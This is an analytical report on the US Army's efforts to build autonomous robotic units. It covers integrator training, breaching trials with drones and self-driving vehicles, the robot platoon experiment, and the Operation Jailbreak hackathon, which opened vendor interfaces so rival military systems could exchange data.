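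Candidates for the 19-week course went through interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of basic coding, software and robotics. Students wrote code, flew drones, drove ground robots and linked them through mesh networks, in which each machine relays data for the others. Slayton (2026) reported in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* that they also learned to build machines that navigate with their own sensors when GPS and radio fail. For the final exercise, they designed, 3D-printed and programmed a new robot under field conditions.

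The integrators' job is mainly to advise. A brigade commander who wants to scout a town with robots would ask an integrator which machines can do it, how they will communicate and what will probably go wrong. Maj. Gen. Jason Slider, who commands the school, called the graduates "systems architects".

Ten graduates are very few for what the Army wants. One has stayed on as an instructor, which leaves at most nine for units in the field, while dozens of brigades could claim one under Telle's memo. Slayton wrote that the graduates would begin in special operations units, so the integrators promised to the experimental units that FASCOM supports may come from later classes. LaNeve said the Army was already "scaling this", but a school spokesman, Maj. George Wasickanin, told Lawrence only that the programme might grow beyond special operations.

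*Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) reports that the first class of the Robotics and Technology Integrators Course finished at Fort Bragg on 29 May. That class was separate from the ten warrant officers, because they had barely started their own 19-week course, which has a similar name, by then.

Drone operators are less scarce. The Army was training about 30 soldiers a week in Arizona for the 15X job, according to *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026), which would be about 1,500 a year at that pace. Not all of them would be additional people, because everyone in the Army's old drone operator and drone repairer jobs is moving into 15X, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The Army merged the two jobs because one soldier can both fly and fix a small drone.

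The number of soldiers an autonomous unit needs depends on how many it takes to control each robot, and the Army has not yet got that ratio right. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*, Col. Scott Shaw, then in charge of developing new capabilities for ground combat units, said that some robots needed two soldiers each. He wanted one soldier to control many robots. At two soldiers per robot, a unit with 50 robots would need 100 operators, plus cooks and mechanics. It would save no people, though it could still keep them out of the line of fire. Software that drives well enough to be left alone would reduce the number of operators. The Modern War Institute at West Point expects soldiers to move from flying single aircraft to supervising many systems and checking the software's recommendations, which takes more training than steering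 does.

### Fort Rucker's new title

When the Army ordered the units, it also named Fort Rucker, the Alabama base where it trains its helicopter pilots, as its centre of excellence for unmanned aircraft and autonomy. An Army centre of excellence usually runs the schools and writes the manuals for its subject. Lawrence dates the announcement to Tuesday 13 October, while Knowles dates it to the Monday, probably by mistake.

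LaNeve's reason for using the base was that soldiers and commercial technology could come together there, so that the Army could "test technology the way we intend to fight it". The base was already a good candidate because the pairing of crewed and uncrewed helicopters began there, and the 2025 drone course collected data on crash rates and performance for five kinds of drone. The course's director, Capt. Rachel Martin, said the Army needed it because "we're behind globally".

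Political support from Senator Katie Britt of Alabama also helped Fort Rucker. She wrote to Army leaders in 2024 asking them to consider the base for the unmanned aircraft mission, backed a clause in the annual defence bill that made the Army brief Congress on its basing plans, and led another letter in December 2025. Her support doesn't make the choice a bad one, but without it the base might have had to wait longer.

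It is less clear whether the title covers autonomy beyond aircraft. Knowles calls Fort Rucker the centre for unmanned aircraft "and Autonomy", while Lawrence's "UAS Autonomy Center of Excellence" could mean autonomy in aircraft only. Under the broader reading, an aviation base would also have a say in the robots that plough minefields and the boats that supply islands. Fort Rucker clearly suits two of LaNeve's six units, the helicopters and aerial surveillance, but it would need a lot of outside help with the other four.

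### Could an Army robot work like a delivery robot?

Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, cites Coco, a company whose small wheeled robots carry restaurant meals along city pavements, as a reason for optimism. Federal News Network quoted him as saying that if one of those robots can get goods from one place to another, "surely your Army can figure this out".

He is right about part of the problem. Cheap commercial machines now find routes and avoid obstacles every day, so the Army has no technical excuse for still putting a driver in every supply truck on quiet roads behind the front. The comparison works best on those roads and on open water, where there are few obstacles.

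Pavements, though, are flat, and companies can map them. While he led Army Futures Command, Gen. James Rainey complained about demonstrations in which one truck followed another round a car park and ran over the kerb. He said a robot tank that could race through deep mud might come "someday", according to Breaking Defense. Software has improved since, as the Ripsaw's mine clearing shows, but vehicles in combat can still meet obstacles too new to be on a map, such as fresh shell craters.

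Jamming is a bigger problem for the comparison with delivery robots. A delivery robot can use GPS and the mobile phone network, and a person can take over remotely when it can't proceed on its own. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam both satellite navigation and radio links every day. The robotics course at Fort Bragg teaches students to build machines that can navigate without either, but a truck without a radio link still can't receive word that the unit it is supplying has moved.

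Unlike the delivery robot, a combat robot has enemies trying to destroy it. The delivery robot can safely stop on a pavement and wait for help when it is unsure, but stopping in front of an enemy is close to the worst thing a combat robot can do. "If you move exposed, you're going to be targeted," Gibbs told Breaking Defense in May. Shaw's requirement that combat robots survive some damage means adding armour, which increases weight and cost. The people nearby are targets too, and Martin called the operators of small drones the most sought-after target on the battlefield.

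The best argument in Miller's defense is that an army can tolerate less reliable machines than a restaurant can. If the machines are attritable, meaning cheap enough for a commander to accept losing them, he can send five supply robots and be content when three arrive. Gibbs has argued for this approach, which he calls "trivial mass", after small attack drones made expensive ground vehicles much harder to protect. It would suit ammunition runs, smoke and perhaps mine ploughs, but is much less suitable for missile launchers, because the launchers and their missiles are expensive and the Army has few of them.

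## What have earlier trials of robots in Army units shown?

In Army trials since 2023, robots have carried explosives to minefields, laid smoke and blown gaps in wire while soldiers stayed at a distance. Most of these trials were demonstrations in which everyone knew where the obstacle was and nobody tried to stop the machines. Against opponents who could choose their own moves, small drones did well and ground robots played a smaller part. The only unit built around robots in any of these trials was a platoon of 18 soldiers.

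The Army's hardest peacetime test is a rotation at one of its four Combat Training Centers, which White (2026) describes in *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing*. A visiting brigade spends 14 days fighting a resident opposing force that knows the ground and tries to win. The two sides fire lasers instead of bullets, and umpires rule on what a bomb or drone would have hit. A live-fire exercise uses real explosives against targets that cannot shoot back, so it can show that a charge cuts wire. Testing whether the robot carrying the charge would have reached the wire requires an opponent free to choose its own tactics.

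### Project Sandhills

Since late 2022, engineers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, have been working on robots that clear mines and obstacles, in an effort called Project Sandhills. Bradford (2023) filmed an early trial for *Sandhills Project* that December. The latest trial ran from 17 to 28 August 2026 under the 20th Engineer Brigade.

The Army's own account, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026), describes two lanes. On one, soldiers drew up digital routes and sent self-driving trucks to breach the obstacles. On the other, a vehicle supported the breach with a rocket-assisted line charge, and a truck with a counter-drone gun shot down drones "within seconds". A Defense Daily reporter watched the trial on 21 August, and the resulting article, *Interview with Col. Burges and Col. Monaghan*, lists some of the equipment: a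 Ford F-250 pickup with driving software from Forterra, small drones that looked for mines, and others that scouted and attacked the defenders.

The counter-drone gun, a shotgun on a turret, was new to Sandhills and was added because of experience in Ukraine. Roaten's *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles* reports that the project's first phase produced the Lancer, a robot based on a Polaris utility vehicle, which went to Ukraine in 2025 without any defence against drones. Command Sgt. Maj. Corey Wilkens of the 20th Engineer Brigade said that the engineers decided after that experience that they had to have a drone defence. Two of the four F-250s in the new phase carry the gun, and a soldier has to authorise it to fire. Its maker gives it a range of 10 to 100 metres against fast drones. The soldier has very little time to decide, because a drone flying at 100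 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under four seconds.

Allums calls the clearing of the obstacles successful but does not give the number of attempts, failures or times a soldier had to take over. The article came out two days before the trial ended. It describes the trucks as autonomous in some passages and semi-autonomous in others. The brigade and the companies ran the trial, and one of those companies, Forterra, had announced its second Sandhills contract on 31 July (Forterra, 2026). The account is decent evidence that engineers can work the equipment together on a prepared range, but it gives little indication of how often the equipment fails.

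The brigade planned to take part in a larger exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in the autumn, where the trucks might have faced an opponent free to choose its own tactics. No result seems to have become public by early December. In July, before the August trial, the Army chose Forterra, Caterpillar, IDV USA and Overland AI to build prototypes for its EABC breaching project.

### PhantomX and robotic breaching at Fort Hood

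III Armored Corps announced PhantomX in April 2026 as the name for a collection of experiments at Fort Hood, Texas. The U.S. Army's *Fort Hood announces 2026 innovation effort* (2026) lists experiments ranging from attack drones and self-driving vehicles to an underground field hospital, so PhantomX has no single result to judge.

Among the earlier trials, the 36th Engineer Brigade's work on breaching is the closest to LaNeve's order, and it began before the name was in use. In October 2025, Roaten reported in *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC* that soldiers were rehearsing with a self-driving vehicle from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and were to pair it with a mine-clearing line charge for the first time. The brigade gave its demonstration on 30 October (Villalobos, 2025, *Machine Assisted Rugged Soldier*). In a live-fire exercise,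 the DARPA vehicle took a 1,000-pound line charge across rugged ground to its firing point (U.S. Air Force, 2025, *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*).

In *Innovating warfighting* (Connery, 2026), Spc. James Chubb, a combat engineer, said that most of the time the operator gives the vehicle a GPS point "and it does the rest". Where the ground gets too narrow or difficult, the operator takes over with a controller. Chubb did this from inside an armoured vehicle. He put an engineer's life expectancy in an ordinary breach at "about 8%", though this was a soldier's remark, not a measured casualty rate. *The US Army goes into the breach* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army itself assumes it could lose half the force assigned to a deliberate breach.

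The Army called the brigade's work "the first operational test" of ground robots for explosive breaching. In Pentagon buying, an operational test usually means a formal trial that independent testers judge, but the announcement mentions only the brigade and DARPA, which ran the project. More tests with live explosives were planned.

The Army also awarded a $2 million contract for self-driving vehicles for Fort Hood's 1st Cavalry Division, after competitive field tests. Army Recognition's *US Army Expands PhantomX to Drive Loitering Munitions Autonomy and Breaching Capabilities* identifies the winner as Overland AI. Army Recognition's analyst, Evan Lerouvillois, thinks the decisive question is whether such vehicles can keep up with an armoured force through jamming, dust and sudden changes of orders, but nothing published about Fort Hood so far shows whether they can.

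### Self-driving infantry vehicles

In August 2025 the Army awarded Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI a total of about $15.5 million to put their driving software on the light trucks that carry infantry squads. John (2025) reported in *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* that soldiers were to evaluate the prototypes in May 2026. Col. Ken Bernier, the project manager, said the Army wanted to assess "the reliability of commercial autonomy", according to Breaking Defense.

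Reliability is the right thing to measure, but the Army does not seem to have published what the soldiers found. The most useful figures would be the distance driven and the number of times a soldier had to take over, counted separately for roads, open country and woods. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a supply unit with 20 trucks would need two standby drivers or 20.

The companies have published accounts of other trials. Overland AI (2025) reported that soldiers from four brigades used two of its ULTRA vehicles to carry out 15 missions, by day and night, at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri. Defence Blog's *Overland AI showcases drone-ready combat vehicle* describes soldiers from the 27th Engineer Battalion using the company's software on a small Army load carrier in 2025 during Project Convergence, a large Army experiment. By the end, they could start the system, run breaching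 missions and shut it down on their own. The claim that soldiers can learn this quickly is plausible, since other trials found the same. But Overland AI sells the software, and the number of missions does not show how much help the vehicles needed.

Forterra's software also ran on a heavier truck that laid mines at Camp Grayling, Michigan, in May 2026. Soldiers from the 4th Engineer Battalion first fired inert canisters from the truck by remote control. The system then laid two minefields without human help, according to *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026), which drew on an announcement by Picatinny Arsenal, the Army's weapons development centre. Defenders usually lay mines before the enemy arrives, so minelaying is an easier task to automate first than a breach under fire. The Army planned more realistic scenarios for July.

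### The robotic breach at Fort Polk

The most detailed account of a robotic breach comes from the 101st Airborne Division. In April 2026, its 3rd Mobile Brigade took more than 500 drones to the training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where it fought the resident opposing force, Geronimo. At the end of the rotation, robots breached a trench line in a separate live-fire exercise. Col. Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, described both the fight and the breach in a briefing that Wright (2026) transcribed in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*.

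Bell had told a company commander to make the breach "uncontested" for the riflemen. Drones first struck jammers and sensors. Another 25 then hit bunkers and fighting positions, in five waves according to *Preparing for the future fight* (Welch, 2026). Once smoke covered the breach point, two drones blew gaps in the wire, and two ground robots, each with a 28-pound charge, cleared the mines and the rest of the obstacle. By Bell's count, the breach took 35 drones and a little over 100 pounds of explosive, and cost less than three artillery barrages. That comparison is loose because a barrage has no fixed size. The drones the division builds itself cost about $750 each, but the larger drones and the ground robots would add to the total.

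Bell judged the breach a success and told Welch that the machines "absolutely did what we asked". But Bell commands the unit and set the task, and the press accounts rely on him. Although the robots were not under fire, the exercise showed that a company can carry out the steps in the right order with real explosives, which is more than most demonstrations attempt.

The robots had a supporting role in the fight against Geronimo. One of Bell's battalions moved more than 17 kilometres around the opposing force undetected, and he credited disciplined infantry, with drones helping them scout. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put 'steel' between soldiers and the breach* (2026) reports that a ground robot with a machine gun guarded an artillery battery, which freed soldiers to attack. A ground robot could free soldiers from guard duty even if it never drives well.

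Supply was a bigger problem. The brigade brought 228 one-way attack drones, and Bell said the challenge was "making sure you don't run out". He estimated that a brigade in sustained combat needs 1,000 to 1,500 drones a week, a figure also reported in *101st soldiers use drones to drop grappling hooks, breach razor wire* (Seck, 2026). By that estimate, the brigade's stock would have lasted less than two days. The division's workshop could not have made up the difference. If one soldier builds two drones a day, building 1,000 a week would take about 70 soldiers doing nothing else.

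Brig. Gen. Terry Tillis, who commands the Army's training in Germany, told an AUSA audience that the number of drones in a rotation there had risen from about 400 to almost 2,000 within a year, and that more than 1,000 of those were meant to be used up. According to White, the earlier figure was low partly because of German airspace restrictions and partly because some units arrived without any drones they knew how to use.

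### The experimental platoon and Fort Irwin

The Army's first robot platoon is the closest any of these trials came to an autonomous unit. In September 2023 the Army chose an infantry company at Fort Moore, Georgia, to form it. The platoon's 18 soldiers had two robot dogs, drones for scouting and attack, and three ORIGIN vehicles, which usually carried machine guns. They learned to use the equipment in a week and to deal with its faults in about two.

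In March 2024 the platoon went to Fort Irwin for that year's Project Convergence, where it took part in a live-fire exercise and worked with a cavalry squadron and a parachute battalion against the resident opposing force. An article in the U.S. Army's journal *Infantry* reports that in the platoon's exercises the drone section had "tremendous success destroying entire platoons and armored vehicles" before any soldier fired. The ground robots drew fire away from soldiers but needed much more work on toughness, power and remote control. The article, which was part of the Army's effort to prepare other units for the robots, does not report how many robots survived or how many fights the platoon won. It is more convincing than most of the later announcements because it openly describes the ground robots' problems.

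One problem was that soldiers in the leading rifle platoon often opened fire before the ground robots had met the enemy, and so lost the robots' main benefit. Practice might fix this, though better software would not.

The Army next planned to give two sets of prototype equipment to two ordinary units. The plan to field a first permanent platoon in fiscal 2027 covered versions for armoured and infantry forces, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. The plan is not yet late, but it is unclear whether it survived the Army's reorganisations. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an "Autonomy Formation" effort in the fiscal 2026 budget for the same two kinds of force. This may be the same plan under another name.

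### Transforming in Contact

The Army had more success making experiments permanent with Transforming in Contact, a programme in which ordinary brigades tried out commercial equipment and reorganised around it. The first three were light infantry brigades, which trained with the equipment in Louisiana, Hawaii and Germany. They used many drones, tablets and phones, and fewer ground robots. Alex Miller said the trials had shown a need to "get away from a one-to-one from operator to machine", according to DefenseScoop's *Next iteration of Army's 'transforming-in-contact' will focus on autonomy*.

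The second phase, in 2025, extended the programme to two divisions, armoured and Stryker brigades and the National Guard, and paid more attention to robots. In *Transforming in Contact alters Army in unexpected ways*, Lacdan (2025) reports for the Army's news service that the first brigade to take part ended up with the highest retention rate in its division. This is an encouraging sign for morale, but it does not show that the brigade fought better.

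In the first phase, brigades put drones, attack munitions and other equipment into new strike or reconnaissance companies, which are the useful precedent for FASCOM. By April 2026, Bell's brigade had a "multi-functional reconnaissance company" as part of its organisation and sent it up to 15 kilometres ahead of the infantry at Fort Polk. An experimental unit can therefore become a regular one within a couple of years. But this company consisted of scouts, drone crews and electronic warfare soldiers, and it did not depend on self-driving vehicles.

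Ground robots are also becoming part of ordinary training. The "new basics" for the 2nd Cavalry Regiment, which joined the second phase, now include learning to use ground robots, fly drones and defend against drones, according to Stassis (2026) in *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*.

### The same problems keep coming back

Radio links are the most common weakness. In live fires at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, Bell's soldiers lost contact with their attack drones when the drones flew behind a line of trees. The division then added guidance that lets a drone lock on to a target and continue without the operator. At Fort Irwin, ground robots could work farther away when a drone relayed the signal, and the platoon's account recommends a dedicated relay aircraft. It also warns that drones, robots and radios can jam one another unless someone plans their frequencies.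 The links still needed work two years later, when a Sandhills session on 10 June 2026 focused on securing them, as Hernandez (2026) recorded in *20th Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project*.

Harper (2026) writes in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* that the Pentagon has found ground robots harder to adopt than drones, partly because ground robots must cross rough terrain. Drones can fly over it. In June 2026, engineers of the Oregon National Guard used a drone to carry a live Bangalore torpedo, a tube of explosive, to a wire obstacle in gusts of 25 miles an hour, and the explosive cleared a path. But a drone of that size cannot lift the 1,000-pound line charge that the ground vehicle carried at Fort Hood, so the Army still needs a ground vehicle for deep minefields.

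Power gets less attention in the published accounts. The platoon's article calls managing it critical but gives no running times, so it is hard to say how long a robot can watch or fight before it needs a new battery or more fuel. Batteries also perform worse in the cold. According to Peck (2026) in *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*, the Army plans to test supply robots for the Arctic at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, which should give a better idea of how well they work in those conditions.

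Repair is easy to overlook in trials because the manufacturers are often present. At Sandhills, industry developers worked beside the soldiers, and company representatives helped train the first robot platoon. Col. Justin Pritchard, who commands the engineers at Fort Hood, said the real challenge included how to "troubleshoot, maintain and replace" machines that the enemy might destroy. A unit in combat would need its own mechanics and spare parts, and probably spare robots.

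There has been little public testing since Fort Irwin of how many soldiers each machine needs. The platoon's ground section had nine soldiers for three ORIGINs and two robot dogs, which is close to Shaw's figure of two soldiers each for some robots. Each armed ORIGIN needed one soldier to drive it and another to control the gun. Better software could free the driver, but the gunner would still be needed for as long as the Army wants a person to fire the weapon.

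## What did the Army's hackathon before the conference do?

For one soldier to control several robots, the control software has to exchange data with every machine, and equipment from different companies often cannot do that. The Army tried to fix this with Operation Jailbreak, which ran from May to late August 2026. Engineers from competing companies worked side by side to connect their drones, sensors, weapons and command-and-control software, the programs commanders use to see the battlefield and send orders. By the Army's count, the first event opened more than 74 systems to data exchange, and some of the results reached troops in the Middle East before it ended. It is less clear how well the connections will work under jamming or after the companies change their software.

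### Why the systems could not exchange data

An interface is the agreed way one system sends data or commands to another. In software it is usually an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. A phone app can show a weather forecast because the forecasting service publishes its API. If a radar's maker keeps the API to itself, other companies cannot easily use the radar's data. Open interfaces can still be incompatible, for example when one system reports height in feet and the next expects metres.

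Some Army equipment dates from the 1980s, and for decades the Army paid engineers to connect systems by hand. These connections "frequently failed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army and defense sector announce, 'Right to Integrate' hackathon sprint* (2026). Soldiers in some command posts had to gather data from eight or nine screens. Hale (2026), in *‘Only engineers keen on solving code'*, cites a Financial Times report that an American counter-drone system in Romania could not connect to an American radar.

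Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, put much of the blame on the Army. In DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026), he said the government had created "a perverse incentive" by being the sole customer and never properly asking for open systems. A company selling to such a customer has little reason to make a rival's equipment easier to plug in.

The Army calls its answer the "right to integrate," meaning it should be able to connect the equipment it buys to other companies' equipment. So far, this is more a policy and a demand than a legal right. Operation Jailbreak was its first big test.

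### Six hundred people at Fort Carson

Dan Driscoll, then the Army secretary, called the heads of the first companies within about 24 hours. He thought each had been unwilling to open its systems until it was sure the others would too. On 5 May the Army announced the effort with ten companies, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and RTX. The next day, an online API Marketplace opened where companies publish their interfaces and instructions for using them.

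The first event took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, home of the 4th Infantry Division. MeriTalk's *Army Pushes First Jailbroken Defense Systems to CENTCOM* gives its dates as 7 May to 6 June, although the Army described it as a three-week hackathon. It began with engineers from roughly 20 companies and grew to about 600 participants and more than 50 companies. The companies paid their own costs and could not send sales staff. The Army supplied lawyers, cyber teams and soldiers who write software.

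Driscoll called it the "largest hackathon in human history", which is hard to believe, since civilian hackathons have drawn several times as many people. Levi Miller (2026), in *What Operation Jailbreak Taught Me About the Future of Drone Defense*, an account from the counter-drone company Fortem, more plausibly calls it the largest in the Army's history.

The operation is named after the practice of removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. The companies opened their own interfaces, and their engineers spent the time documenting, translating and testing. Ceder (2026), in *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy*, writes that the Army asked companies to break into each other's networks, but this makes the access sound less consensual than it was.

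According to the radar maker MatrixSpace, a company first exposes its interface and publishes the documentation, then shows that three things work. The first is a "heartbeat", a short message sent at regular intervals to confirm that the system is on and connected. The second is the data, such as a radar's detections. The third is tasking, in which the command software sends an instruction back to the system, for example to search a different part of the sky.

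AeroVironment (2026) published specifications for finding a drone on the network, reading its status and giving it flight instructions. They are in standard formats that other companies' programmers can use without a private meeting. The company reports that it connected its Switchblade 400 attack drone to an Army command system, the Integrated Battle Command System – Maneuver (IBCS-M), without custom code on either side. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it is specific enough for the Army to check.

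Most of the effort went into air defence because of Iran's one-way attack drones. Danfelt (2026), in *CSC2 ‘Breaks Out’ at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak*, reports that engineers also connected software for chemical, biological and nuclear warnings to Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software. Two managers of Army business systems came on 12 and 13 May to look for ways to bring logistics and personnel data to units in the field, according to the U.S. Army's *Connecting Soldiers to Army Business Systems*. A unit with many robots would need that data as much as any gun crew, for example to locate spare parts.

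The U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026) reports 74 "jailbroken" capabilities, which seems to mean systems with newly opened interfaces. These systems may not all be able to exchange data with one another, and the article does not give the number of working links.

### From one company's radar to another company's gun

The best-documented result is a pair of counter-drone robots that six companies put together in about two days. Ben Meager, head of the robot maker AZAK, admitted in DefenseScoop's *Two days, one drone killer* (2026) that he had parked his vehicle next to the Bullfrog, a gun turret he had wanted for more than a year. The Bullfrog, made by Allen Control Systems, is a machine gun that aims itself at drones.

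AZAK supplied both vehicles, according to Defence Blog's *Six companies built an autonomous hunter-killer robot in under a week*. One finds the target with a Leonardo DRS radar, and the other shoots at it with the Bullfrog. Havoc's software drives the vehicles, Picogrid's software connects the parts, and Lattice manages the fight.

Here is how one message might travel through such a team. The numbers are invented and the steps simplified.

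The radar detects a drone 1,200 metres to the north-east, at a height of 100 metres. Its software produces a short record with the distance, direction, height and time. So far, the record gives the drone's position only relative to the radar, which sits on a vehicle that moves.

Translation software then turns the record into a form that Lattice accepts. It adds the vehicle's position and heading, and calculates that the drone is about 850 metres east and 850 metres north of the vehicle. A one-degree error in the heading shifts the calculated position by about 21 metres. If the next program reads the drone's height of 100 metres as 100 feet, it places the drone 70 metres too low.

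Lattice compares the new record with reports from other sensors so that one drone does not appear on the screen as two. It then proposes a weapon. If the rules require a soldier's approval, it would come at this point.

Lattice then sends the drone's position to the gun. More translation software converts that position into the angles the turret must turn through, measured from the second vehicle. The turret's own sensors can then do the fine aiming. After firing, the gun sends confirmation, and the radar checks whether the drone is still there.

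Delay at any step makes a drone's reported position less accurate. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in a second, so if a record arrives half a second late, the position in it is off by about 14 metres. The receiving software can correct for this if the record includes an accurate timestamp. The Army describes the exchange at Fort Carson as "real time", but its articles on the event do not give a figure for the delay.

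The six companies showed the robots to Driscoll within a week, which is impressive given how long the Army usually takes to connect systems. That speed supports the argument that closed interfaces had been a large part of the problem. However, DefenseScoop describes the robots driving around a parking lot and doesn't describe them shooting down a drone. Havoc and AZAK say they could build thousands, but a spokesperson had nothing to announce when DefenseScoop asked whether the Army planned to buy any.

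### Why a shared format saves so much work

Suppose, as an illustration, that a unit has 20 systems, each with its own interface, and wants every system to exchange data with every other. Each system needs 19 connections. Multiplying 20 by 19 counts every connection twice, once from each end, so the total is

20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 connections.

If all 20 systems use one shared format instead, each needs only one software adapter to translate between its own format and the shared one, for a total of 20. Adding a twenty-first system would then take one more adapter, compared with 20 new connections if every pair of systems is linked directly. For 74 systems, the totals are 74 adapters and 2,701 connections.

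The real saving is smaller, because many systems don't need to exchange data. If the unit had ten sensors and ten weapons, and only had to link each sensor to each weapon, it would need 100 connections. A shared format also loses any detail it has no place for, and changing the format can mean rewriting every adapter.

The number of translations would fall from 190 to 20 if the companies agreed on a common format or all connected to the same command software. Publishing the interfaces helps engineers write each translation faster, but they would still have to write one for every pair if the twenty interfaces differ.

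At Fort Carson, Lattice often served as that common point. The two robots and the chemical warning software connected through it, and MatrixSpace connected its radar through "Anduril Lattice/IBCS-M". This approach gets results quickly, but it gives Anduril a strong position. If Anduril changed Lattice's interface, the other companies would have to adapt. To avoid depending on one supplier, the Army needs control over the shared format, or at least a second program that can use it.

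Miller, the Army's technology chief, said in the May announcement that standards had come and gone in the department for decades, while companies implemented them badly or kept their interfaces closed. Unlike in those earlier efforts, engineers at Fort Carson had to make the connection work in front of the customer.

### From Fort Carson to the Middle East, and a second event

Driscoll wanted most of the updates to reach Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, within 30 days. "If not, we are failing," he told reporters on 28 May. The first updates, command-and-control systems that bring together counter-drone radars and cameras, had already gone out by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Army’s effort to ‘jailbreak’ systems already reaching troops overseas* (2026).

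The practical aim was to let new interceptors, which the Army had bought in a hurry during the war with Iran, use data from radars it already owned. SOFX's *U.S. Army Deploys Jailbroken Systems to Middle East in Operation Jailbreak* (2026) reports that Driscoll said the equipment in the region totaled 23,000 pieces. Updating every item that needs it, and checking that each still works, is a much bigger job than connecting one of each type in Colorado.

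After the first event, a team moved to Redstone Arsenal in Alabama for a stage called "JB 1.5", to test the new connections and fix weaknesses until the equipment was ready for operations. Kienzle (2026), in *PAE Fires Establishes "Reveille Forge" to Accelerate Rapid Integration and Capability Delivery*, reports that the Army's buying office for fires then opened a permanent site there, Reveille Forge, for the same kind of work.

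A company that brings a product to Reveille Forge must connect it to a government-owned architecture before any formal discussion of what the product can do. Testing follows that discussion. This reverses the usual order, in which the Army chose equipment first and worked out how to connect it later. The requirement also partly answers the worry about Anduril, if the government controls the architecture in practice and keeps enough engineers to maintain it.

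The second main event ended in late August. Much less is public about it than about Fort Carson, and no comparable count of companies, soldiers or connected systems seems to have been published. The best evidence is the Army's closing statement, quoted by Ceder, in which the Army claimed the completed effort proved that autonomous machines, sensors, weapons and command software can "exchange real-time data seamlessly across disparate vendors".

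The engineers at Fort Carson connected equipment from rival companies, so "can" is fair, but "seamlessly" is much harder to accept without knowing how many attempts, failures and interruptions there were.

### Driscoll's comparison with Ukraine

Driscoll's idea for the hackathon came from a visit to Germany, where Ukrainians showed him their networks, including Delta, a system that combines information from many battlefield sources into one current picture. He said in May that everything he had seen in his 15 or 16 months as Army secretary was "not as integrated, not as simple, and not as effective" for the soldier.

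The comparison rests on a demonstration and Driscoll's impression of it. Neither he nor the Army offered measurements, such as how long each side takes to pass a target from a drone to a gun. But Driscoll had little to gain by exaggerating the Army's weakness, apart from support for his reforms. Ukraine has also used Delta in a war against an enemy that attacks its networks every day, while the American connections have had far less of that kind of testing.

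By the Army's account, Ukraine succeeded because every company had to expose its API to join the system. The Army copied this rule at Fort Carson. Other Ukrainian advantages are harder to copy. Ukraine is fighting one war on its own territory, and its programmers can hear from a front-line unit in the morning and change the software that night. The US Army has to support old equipment on several continents, work with the other services and allies, and follow peacetime rules on security and contracts.

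Driscoll described Ukraine as running "a hackathon as a country every single day". If he was right, a four-week event in Colorado reproduces only a small part of what makes the Ukrainian system work. Reveille Forge is closer to the Ukrainian model because it is permanent, though it is in Alabama, far from any front line.

### Next Generation Command and Control

Before the hackathon, the Army had already begun building a network around open interfaces through Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its main programme for using commercial technology to bring commanders data on fires, supply, intelligence and other matters. The May announcement describes the hackathon as extending the NGC2 approach to a broader range of systems. It does not say which of the new connections will feed NGC2, but a commander's network would be of little use without data from the sensors and weapons that the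 engineers connected.

*Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes prototypes that teams of companies were building with the 4th Infantry Division at Fort Carson and the 25th Infantry Division. In the 4th's exercises, AI models searched sensor data and proposed targets. The commander then reviewed the information and decided whether to order a fire mission.

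The programme matters to the autonomous units because LaNeve wants those units at corps level, and the Army is working out what AI tools each level needs "from Corps to company and below". In the invented minefield breach, software on a working shared network could warn the commander that the smoke was thinning before the plough entered the lane. Operation Jailbreak makes such a warning more plausible but has not demonstrated it, since its first event concentrated on air defence.

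Computing power is one limit. Col. Chris Anderson, who manages data and AI for the Army's network office, told Heininger that AI at headquarters far from the fighting has almost no constraint on storage or computing. "Down at the foxhole," he said, "it's an entirely different story." A robot with a weak radio may be able to report a vehicle's position but not send the video a distant officer would need to check the report.

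Staffing is another constraint. In *The Army wants its units to use more data*, Myers (2026) reported in November that many units are not built to use more data. Even with a perfect connection, a battalion needs people to maintain it and interpret the data.

### What "seamless" still has to cover

Security is the most urgent of the open questions. Every new interface gives an enemy another way to send false data or commands, so the software has to check who is sending each message and what that sender is allowed to do. A false radar track might waste an interceptor, and a false order to an armed robot could be far worse. The Army planned rigorous testing at laboratories in Alabama and Maryland to harden the software, but some updates reached the Middle East while that work was still only planned. This may have been reasonable, since soldiers there faced drone attacks and could not wait for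 perfect software, but the 30-day target conflicted with the security work.

Jamming hardly features in the published accounts. DefenseScoop's reporter saw thick yellow cables hanging from the ceiling at Fort Carson, and engineers could test equipment in a nearby motor pool. Starting with cables is sensible because it avoids radio problems while programmers fix the others. But a robot in a minefield has to use radio, and two systems that share a data format still can't exchange data if the enemy blocks the signal. A fair test would repeat the exchange over links that drop out and record how old the data was when it arrived.

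Any software update might break a working link between systems, even in peacetime. If each of 20 systems gets four updates a year, the unit receives 80, or more than one a week. Somebody has to test each new version with the other systems before soldiers receive it. Reveille Forge could do this for air defence and other fires. Supply boats and breaching robots would need a similar arrangement.

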